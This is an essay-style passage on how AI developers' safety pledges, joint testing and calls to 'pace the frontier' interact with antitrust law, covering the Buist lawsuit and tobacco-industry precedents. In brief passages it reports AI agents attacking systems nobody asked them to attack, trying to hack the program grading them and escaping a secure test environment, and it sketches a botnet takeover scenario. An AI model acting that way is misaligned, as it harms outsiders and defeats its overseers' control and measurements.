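The British and South Korean governments obtained a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later twenty, agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below them. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.AI, which American agencies have since accused of distillation.

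Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, so its duty to stop does not depend on what the others do. This distinguishes the promise from an agreement among rivals to restrict output, which it can look like at first. The same freedom also makes the promise weak. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) objects that the developers write the rules, grade their own compliance and can revise the frameworks whenever they like.

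Some of these commitments have since become law. The companies' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, though the developers still decide most of its contents.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It calls for outside assessments, internal controls to monitor what models can do, and an independent board-level committee to review progress. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project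 optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The most recent pledge came out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations, drafted ten principles for "human-centred" AI, and the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

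### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic made an unusually clear promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

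Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

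The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most on AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's own plan includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for problems. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access could not use their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone.

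The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers believe Anthropic broke its word. The change also bears on collusion. A company can promise to hold back regardless of its rivals without creating an antitrust problem, because it has agreed nothing with anyone. But if it will hold back only if its rivals do, it needs to know what they are doing and has a reason to want an agreement. By September, Anthropic's chief executive was the most prominent advocate of pacing the whole industry.

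### Matching a rival down, or up

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements if a rival has already released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened, announce its own change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

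This resembles a shop's promise to match any competitor's lower price. Like the Agri Stats reports, such promises can discourage price cuts despite sounding aggressive, because rivals expect an immediate match. A promise can also fail to deter a rival if few customers bother to claim the lower price, because the rival still gains by cutting. The shop has then committed itself to following prices down.

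Suppose two developers each earn 10 a month with full safeguards. If one drops them, it can launch sooner and earns 14 a month until the other does the same. If both drop them, customers become wary and each earns 8 a month. Over a year, each developer earns 120 if both keep their safeguards. A developer that drops them first earns 114 if the other follows after three months, but 126 if the other takes five. The threat to drop safeguards in response therefore deters the first developer only if the other can carry it out quickly.

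The result also depends on customers punishing both companies. Shops that match each other's price cuts both lose revenue, but developers that drop safeguards may both save money while other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack, bear the harm. If each would earn 11 without safeguards, the first to drop them earns 14 for a while and 11 afterwards. Both amounts are more than the 10 each earns while both keep safeguards, so the clause would not deter either company.

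OpenAI's conditions make its clause a weaker threat than a price match. The company is free not to respond, and if it does lower its safeguards, they must remain stricter than the rival's, so the rival would keep part of its advantage. The conditions limit how far OpenAI's safeguards could fall, but probably do little to stop a rival from lowering its own first.

Anthropic's February policy commits it to matching competitors' stronger safety measures in some cases. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", delaying development and deployment until it can. If it is clearly in the lead, it will delay as needed to make a strong safety case, unless it loses that lead. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic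 could match at similar cost, it promises only "a significant effort" to match it. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently in July (Anthropic, 2026).

The sugar refiners' "moves" had a similar condition, since an announced price rise went ahead only if the other refiners followed. Anthropic has announced that it will hold back if all its serious competitors show that they are careful. Those competitors could respond by publishing their own safety evidence, and the industry could reach a common level of caution without a meeting. American courts would not ordinarily call that an agreement. It would also be far less harmful than a price rise if the companies treated one another's safeguards only as a minimum. The provision for delay is more sensitive, since a competitor that expected Anthropic to wait would have less reason to hurry.

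An older promise by OpenAI could raise a clearer legal problem. Its charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead argues that OpenAI could stop competing without the other project's agreement, but that project would presumably have to accept its help. A court might then see their arrangement as an agreement to restrict output. But the charter doesn't define "close" or "safety-conscious", so OpenAI may never have to act on the promise.

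### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They published the results on 27 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The companies tested for invented facts and misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not want. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could complete its tests.

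Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was better aligned than its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which kept their errors down, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and got more wrong.

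Both companies published findings that a customer could use against them, whereas the European car makers agreed not to advertise how recyclable their cars were. The exercise also revealed few commercial secrets, because anyone could already buy access to the models. But it was a single trial between two companies, each using its own tests, so the results do not provide a reliable ranking.

The companies' choice to test only released models has become an argument for changing antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggested that they had "potentially" feared regulatory scrutiny if they tested unreleased ones. The companies did not give this reason themselves, and they may equally have wanted to keep their next models secret from a competitor.

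The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, repeated the suggestion in comments to the Justice Department and the FTC. It cited the test as one of two examples of legal uncertainty limiting cooperation among AI developers. Its other example, sharing information about distillation, is better supported by the testimony of the Frontier Model Forum's director.

Developers can have an unreleased model tested without showing it to a competitor. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give early versions of their models to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Center has no competing product. Its staff may miss problems that a rival's engineers would recognise from their own models, but the Center could use rivals' tests without showing them the results.

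### When a safety standard shuts out a competitor

Companies can agree on a safety standard that excludes another company while still competing with one another. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and burner makers, had twice denied its seal of approval to a competing maker of ceramic gas burners. Radiant Burners alleged that the tests were not objective, that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved models, and that the utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed and treated the alleged refusal as a boycott. At that stage it had to assume the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the burner was safe.

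A later case went to a full trial. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980, one of its expert panels approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, but the association's members still had to approve it at their annual meeting. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. Allied Tube, the largest of these makers, recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies to direct the voting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

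In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld Allied Tube's liability and rejected its claim to the immunity that protects lobbying. Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules, and the jury accepted that it had acted at least partly from a sincere belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. Opponents of plastic conduit had warned that it would give off toxic fumes when it burned. A company can therefore break the law in how it secures a safety standard, even if it believes in that standard.

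AI standards could exclude competitors in a similar way. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against the theft of model weights, to address the risk that AI will help people make chemical or biological weapons. A developer that publishes its weights could not meet such a standard, however careful it was in other ways. The concern is genuine, since users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, but open-weight models are also cheap competition. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes in its headline that the big American developers are warning of risk just as Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage.

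Standards can also hurt small developers because compliance costs money. If a framework, an audit and the required tests cost $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for a company with $50 million.

The usual reply is that laws and proposals often exempt small developers. California and New York apply their framework requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's policy likewise recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. Such exemptions address much of the complaint about cost, at least for legal duties, but they would not help a small developer whose customers or insurers insisted on the same certificate that the large companies had. In *Allied Tube*, the jury awarded damages for sales that the plastic conduit maker lost because of the code's influence in the market, apart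 from any law that adopted it.

Exemptions also don't give small companies a say in the rules. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House to discuss regulating frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. A company cannot easily prepare for a standard that only its larger competitors have discussed with the government.

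ICLE asks the American agencies to treat joint safety standards leniently if they remain open and nondiscriminatory. Openness alone would not have protected the makers of plastic conduit, because the steel companies won the vote by signing up new members. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan would therefore also need voting rules that prevent any one commercial group from controlling the result.

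### Holding back findings on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the US government's new standards for resisting quantum computers. They had told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

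*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had asked developers to pause this line of work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Google, which had also reported progress, though to a lesser extent, was not a party to the statement. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

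Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that already protects the internet, which is a good reason for secrecy. Either company would probably have withheld such findings on its own, even without a request from the government.

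The two companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A security researcher with a legitimate need for that help may now find that both refuse, and so gain nothing by switching. The restriction is narrow and has an obvious security purpose, and there is no sign that the companies agreed on anything broader. Still, by preparing a joint statement, each company learned, perhaps before the public did, that the other had an unreleased model capable of finding weaknesses in this cryptography.

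Contact with the government gives the companies only limited legal protection. Felstead notes that a developer would not violate antitrust law if it paused because a law or regulation required it to. A private request from officials does not offer the same protection. Outsiders also cannot check what officials asked for or what each company agreed to do. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models under what resembles "a secret regulatory regime". If several developers delay models at about the same time, outsiders may be unable to tell whether they are responding to official requests or following one another.

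## The 2026 calls to slow AI development and the Buist lawsuit

In September 2026 the leaders of four frontier developers publicly discussed slowing AI development, and six days after the discussion began, some of the developers' customers sued. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they ask a federal court to treat the leaders' remarks as an illegal agreement between rivals. Anyone can read the remarks, so the dispute is mostly about whether they amounted to an agreement and whether customers will get worse models as a result.

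### The July statement, the essay and the replies

Two months earlier, in July, high-ranking employees of several leading developers had signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

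Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a fuller proposal on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up, and set out three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei suggested METR, a research group that tests AI models, and committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did.
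2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The steps can come in a different order. Amodei also wrote that pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that companies halt training or technical progress.

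Elon Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right", according to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and committed the company to the first step. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed in July.

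Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. On 14 September Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

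### Why slow down together?

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a serious way, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He changed his mind because AI's growing ability to build better AI has sped up progress since about the summer of 2026, and he fears that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

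The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance, though the damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but the case for pacing still holds if the date is wrong by a year or two.

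Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that METR found the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year. If developers slowed to one doubling every eight months, task length would still almost triple each year, but safety researchers would have two years to study changes that now arrive in one. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, because current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong.

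A single developer can't gain that time by itself, and Anthropic gave roughly this reason for dropping its promise to pause alone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

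Customers can't be expected to solve the problem either. Most victims of a runaway swarm would never have bought anything from its developer, and a hospital that a botnet has shut down can't protect itself by switching to a more careful AI company. Car buyers similarly had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust. The plaintiffs would prefer that the government impose the same limits on everyone, but Congress has not done so and may not act in time.

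The most serious practical objection concerns companies that do not take part. Meserole told Congress that the American lead was about 4–6 months, much less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. If Chinese developers kept their current speed, they would pass the American companies well before the slowdown ended. But to the extent that they rely on copying American models, slower American progress would slow them too. Whether pacing could work without the third step therefore depends heavily on how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress, which is disputed.

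### What the subscribers allege

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the suit on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They live in Florida and California, judging by Law360's summary, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their models more slowly. They seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

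The plaintiffs object to rival companies imposing a limit on one another without regulation or an antitrust exemption from Congress. They accept that a company may slow its own work and that companies may ask Congress for either measure, and they do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI will be more likely to escape human control if private agreements between profit-seeking companies govern its safety.

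Price-fixing plaintiffs usually have to uncover a secret agreement, but these plaintiffs describe one "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They rely on executives' statements and press reports, and Stan notes that they have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes. They also allege private contact through a working group of company representatives that has met regularly since July. Lehane's remark partly supports this allegation by confirming that three of the companies were talking. However, "several weeks" before 15 September might mean August rather than July, and the remark does not show whether they discussed the speed of development.

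By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded, and the court had not certified a class or tested any of the allegations. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the other three companies' on 15 October. The first case conference is set for 23 December 2026 before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins.

### Did the executives agree to anything?

A complaint survives a motion to dismiss only if the facts it alleges make an agreement plausible. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet customers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. They pointed to the companies' similar behaviour and to one chief executive's remark that competing in a neighbour's territory might earn "a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because each company had its own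 reasons to stay in its territory.

The Buist plaintiffs can point to more than similar behaviour. One competitor proposed coordination, three others replied with approval within days, and three of the four were already meeting. *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) also helps them. In that case, the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make cheaper cinemas raise their ticket prices, and each letter named all eight recipients. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held that competitors can form an illegal conspiracy by knowingly joining a plan they were all invited to join, even if they never discuss it among themselves.

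But the film distributors had received specific terms and acted on them. Amodei's essay gave no speed limit, date or list of forbidden training runs. Anthropic had written earlier in the year that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. The only step Altman is reported to have accepted is the one a company can take alone. Amodei also said that some coordination would need government support, so he arguably proposed a deal that the companies could not yet make.

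The context of the quotations may also matter, because in *Twombly* the Supreme Court allowed judges to read an entire article that a complaint quotes in part. The Buist plaintiffs quote Amodei's claim that pacing would let developers slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which sounds like a proposal to form a cartel. In the full sentence, he says that coordination would give developers time for vital safety work without sacrificing that advantage or the American lead in AI. A judge could still conclude that he was offering rivals a way to compete less, but the sentence also has an innocent reading.

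The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as a sign of intent. This part of their case is weaker. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (2026), a commentary written by ChatGPT and published by Hetzscholdt, cites a WIRED report that OpenAI had also asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would be legal. Careful companies ask such questions before they act, and they would have a reason to stop asking if courts treated the questions as evidence of guilt. Altman's remark also referred to "providing this confidence", which OpenAI could begin to do by admitting evaluators, without agreeing with anyone on how fast to develop AI.

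Based on the public record, the claim against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google looks plausible enough that a judge might allow the plaintiffs to demand internal documents. The claim against SpaceXAI rests largely on Musk's brief endorsement, and Lehane did not name the company as a participant in the talks.

Unlike the subscribers, the Federal Trade Commission can challenge an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a conference call with investors to tell its only major rival how the two could end a price war. Valassis settled. An essay about catastrophic risk is very different from an offer to raise coupon prices, but the case shows that American authorities do not regard a message as harmless just because it is public.

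### Airlines and "capacity discipline"

What airline executives tell investors also reaches rival airlines. Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, studied whether the large, older U.S. airlines used their quarterly earnings calls to coordinate. They searched the call transcripts for mentions of "capacity discipline", the industry's phrase for restraint in adding seats, and compared those mentions with the number of seats airlines offered on each route.

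When all the older carriers serving a route were discussing capacity discipline at the same time, they offered about 2% fewer seats on it. The reduction appeared only under that condition. If each airline had merely been telling investors about cuts it had already decided to make, its seats should have fallen whether or not its rivals were also discussing capacity discipline.

The study can't prove what the executives intended, and it is hard to completely rule out other changes that affected the same carriers at the same time. Still, it is good evidence that competitors can restrain output through remarks that never mention a deal. In 2016 a federal judge refused to dismiss *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation*, a passengers' suit that relied partly on executives' public comments. American and Southwest later settled for $45 million and $15 million.

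The AI executives were much more explicit than the airlines, since they named one another and said they agreed. But airlines publish their schedules, so rivals can check their restraint almost immediately, while an AI developer that praises pacing can keep training at full speed for months without its rivals knowing. Public talk alone could therefore probably do less among AI companies than the airline result suggests. The economists also had thousands of routes to compare, while the September exchange happened once, among four companies.

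### When slower improvement counts as less output

A subscriber to an AI model pays for access to the next version as well as the current one. If rivals agree to release the next version later, or to improve it less, customers get less for their money, much as they would if refiners agreed to sell less sugar. The European Commission punished the German car makers for an agreement that restricted only technical development. American law is less clear on this point because the older smog case ended in a settlement.

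Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show when a pause would risk per se treatment. Under the scheme, a developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities. If the model fails, the developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger.

The legal risk depends on who decides that the others must stop. The risk is low if each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, because no agreement exists, and high if the developers sign a contract with one another. A middle option is for each to hire the same auditor under a separate contract and let it order the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

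Amodei's second step is hard to classify because "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" has two readings. It could mean that no company may proceed until evaluators have checked its model. A developer with better safety engineers could then move faster than its rivals, so the companies would still compete, partly on safety. Or it could mean that no company may improve its models by more than a certain amount each year. A developer would then gain nothing from solving its safety problems early, because it would have to wait anyway.

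Suppose one company needs two months to make a new model safe and another needs six. Under the first reading, they release after two and six months respectively. Under a common six-month wait, the faster company's customers wait four more months, even though no further safety work has been shown to be necessary. A common wait could still be justified if the tests were too poor to show which models were safe, and Amodei's argument depends on researchers still having a great deal to learn. But the companies would then need to explain why they chose six months, and choosing the length of the wait is a decision about output.

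### Could the companies plead safety?

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids made structures unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without considering whether the claim was true, writing that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

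Those words apply closely to AI, because a developer that defends pacing by saying that competition makes AI dangerous is making almost exactly the engineers' argument. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that only Congress could decide that some industry should have less of it.

The developers could answer that the engineers needed a private rule less. Building codes and inspectors already existed to stop unsafe structures, but no American law sets how safe a model must be before its developer may continue training. Felstead also allows that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered only by a failed test, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. A broader inquiry has some precedent. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court ordered a full rule-of-reason analysis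 of an agreement among elite universities to limit competition over financial aid, and told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement opened the universities to more poor students.

The universities could describe that benefit as wider choice for their own customers. AI developers would find it harder to make that argument, because much of the benefit of pacing goes to people who are not their customers. Suppose pacing costs each of 50 million subscribers $2 a month in lost improvements, or $1.2 billion a year in total, and cuts the yearly chance of a botnet causing $300 billion in damage by one percentage point, which is worth $3 billion a year. On these invented figures pacing is worthwhile, but a court that followed *Professional Engineers* would probably count the $1.2 billion and ignore most of the $3 billion.

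The companies' best legal argument may therefore be the narrower one that businesses will not buy powerful models without trustworthy evidence of safety, and that common tests give buyers this evidence and help the market grow. Courts can recognise this as a benefit to competition, but it supports shared tests much better than it supports a shared limit on the speed of development.

Even a good defense may not reassure a company's lawyers. Felstead points out that defendants face years of litigation, triple damages, follow-on class actions, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal enforcement policy.

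### Have subscribers lost anything yet?

The subscribers can claim an overcharge without a rise in monthly prices. They say they are paying the same price for a product that will improve less than it would have under competition, so they are paying more for the quality they get. They concede that the effect has not yet appeared in the models, because the alleged agreement dates from September and development takes months. Damages require proof of an actual loss, but an injunction requires only the threat of one, so the request for an injunction is the stronger part of the suit for now.

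Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. These releases so soon after the essay show that neither company stopped work. But both had probably done most of the training before September, so the releases cannot show whether the next generation will be late.

In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to a headline on the page of Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), OpenAI was also pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. Subscribers may have lost something in both cases, but the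 plaintiffs say a company may react to its own failed test. Without internal records, an outsider can't distinguish such decisions, or responses to official requests, from an agreement between companies.

For some time, statistics would be weak evidence of a slowdown. If the doubling time for task length had risen from four months to five after September, models could handle tasks about 2.3 times as long by March 2027, compared with 2.8 times at the old rate. A company releases only a few leading models in six months, so one unusually good or bad model could hide a difference of that size. Release schedules and computing budgets from before and after 12 September would be much more informative. The plaintiffs' best evidence would be a launch that a company postponed after the essay without a safety test that explained the change.

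### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step in verifying any promise about pacing. Evaluators with access to the training process could notice a forbidden training run within weeks, long before the model went on sale.

In the first section's example, two firms keep to an arrangement if d^L is at least 2/3, where d is the monthly discount factor and L is the detection lag in months. If evaluators cut the lag from nine months to one, the lowest d at which the arrangement holds falls from about 0.956 to 0.667. If firms discount the future only because the arrangement might end for some unrelated reason, they will keep to it when the monthly chance of that is as high as 33% with evaluators, but only about 4.4% without them.

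If the same profits are at stake, the result is the same whether the firms have promised to wait for safety tests or to delay better models so that customers keep paying for old ones. Felstead also argues that the notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

Anthropic's own commitment does not create this problem, because its evaluators check whether Anthropic keeps its promises and no competitor has to promise anything in return. The risk arises if the same evaluators work inside several companies and tell each one how quickly the others are progressing. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work for public authorities, while METR is a private organisation.

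Evaluators could also make a cartel riskier for its members. With employee-like access, they might see a message about delaying a model to protect sales, so executives planning something illegal would be reckless to let them in. This safeguard against collusion depends on the evaluators' contracts. If a company can forbid them to report anything except a breach of its safety rules, they may have to keep quiet about the message.

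What evaluators report to a company's rivals matters just as much. An evaluator could confirm that a company had completed the tests it promised without revealing when training began or how capable the new model is. That would be enough to enforce a rule that every model must pass certain tests, but it would be of little use to companies that had secretly agreed to improve more slowly. If the developers instead adopted a limit on the rate of progress, evaluators would have to measure that rate to enforce the limit, and their reports would show each company how fast its rivals were progressing.

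## Joint action in politics: the tobacco research bodies and the AI companies

The Buist plaintiffs accept that AI companies may jointly ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. American antitrust law largely permits joint lobbying, even when rivals seek a law that would reduce competition. Companies that meet to discuss safety could therefore also agree on what to tell the public and the government, with little to fear from antitrust authorities. American cigarette makers coordinated their public statements for decades, partly through a research committee they had founded with a promise to study the dangers of smoking.

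### A promise to put health first

In 1953 the presidents of five American tobacco companies met to plan a response to growing public concern about smoking and health. The public relations executive John W. Hill convinced the industry's leaders that supporting science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They called people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research by scientists of national repute.

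The tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Its associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, came from a foundation that the sugar industry had formed in 1943 to fund research supporting its position, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

The US government sued the cigarette makers in 1999 under RICO, a federal law against racketeering. After a nine-month trial, Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, ruled that the companies had run a joint scheme to defraud smokers. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of that decision on appeal in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009).

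When the companies published the Frank Statement, they already knew of many substances in cigarette smoke that cause cancer. *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a Department of Justice brief that summarises the trial findings, reports that they insisted for more than 40 years that the link between smoking and disease was an "open question" that needed more research. It also reports that they paid over $600 million to a second joint body, the Tobacco Institute, which put out their press releases and attacked scientists who disagreed. In a 1972 memo, quoted in a passage of Kessler's opinion that SourceWatch reproduces, one of the Institute's staff described the industry's strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

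A research committee suited this strategy because each grant made the companies appear to take the danger seriously and gave officials a reason to wait for the results. Tobacco executives sat on the boards of both bodies. At the Council, company lawyers directed "special projects" meant to produce favourable findings and expert witnesses for lawsuits. The companies then cited the conclusions as independent work without mentioning who had paid for it. They later created the Center for Indoor Air Research to study secondhand smoke and designed it to hide their involvement.

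Research funding can mislead people even if every scientist is honest. Suppose a study of a real danger has a one-in-ten chance of finding nothing. An industry that pays for 50 such studies and publicises only the ones that find nothing will have about five to cite. A reader who doesn't know about the other 45 may think that scientists disagree.

### Agreeing not to compete on health

At the start, the cigarette makers also agreed not to compete by suggesting that their own products were less risky than their rivals'. A memo from their public relations firm ruled out any claim that special filters, toasting or extra length made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what". Cancer Research UK (2006) reported that the trial revealed a "gentleman's agreement" not to harm each other's brands. Each company gave up a selling point, and in return no rival would remind its customers of the danger.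 The European car makers' later agreement not to advertise how recyclable their cars were had a similar purpose.

The agreement also had a political use. The Tobacco Institute's executive committee considered it "of prime importance that the industry maintain a united front" and warned that companies pursuing their own interests, particularly in advertising, would leave the industry vulnerable. If one company admitted that smoking caused cancer, smokers could use the admission against all of them. Liggett eventually made that admission and helped federal and state lawyers with their claims against the other companies. Kessler found that Liggett had withdrawn from the conspiracy.

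The companies still competed on health to some extent. They promoted "light" and low-tar brands to worried smokers, although they knew by the early 1970s that people who switched tended to inhale more deeply or smoke more. The case is strong evidence that rivals can coordinate what they tell the public about a danger, but Kessler found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

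### Why rivals may lobby together

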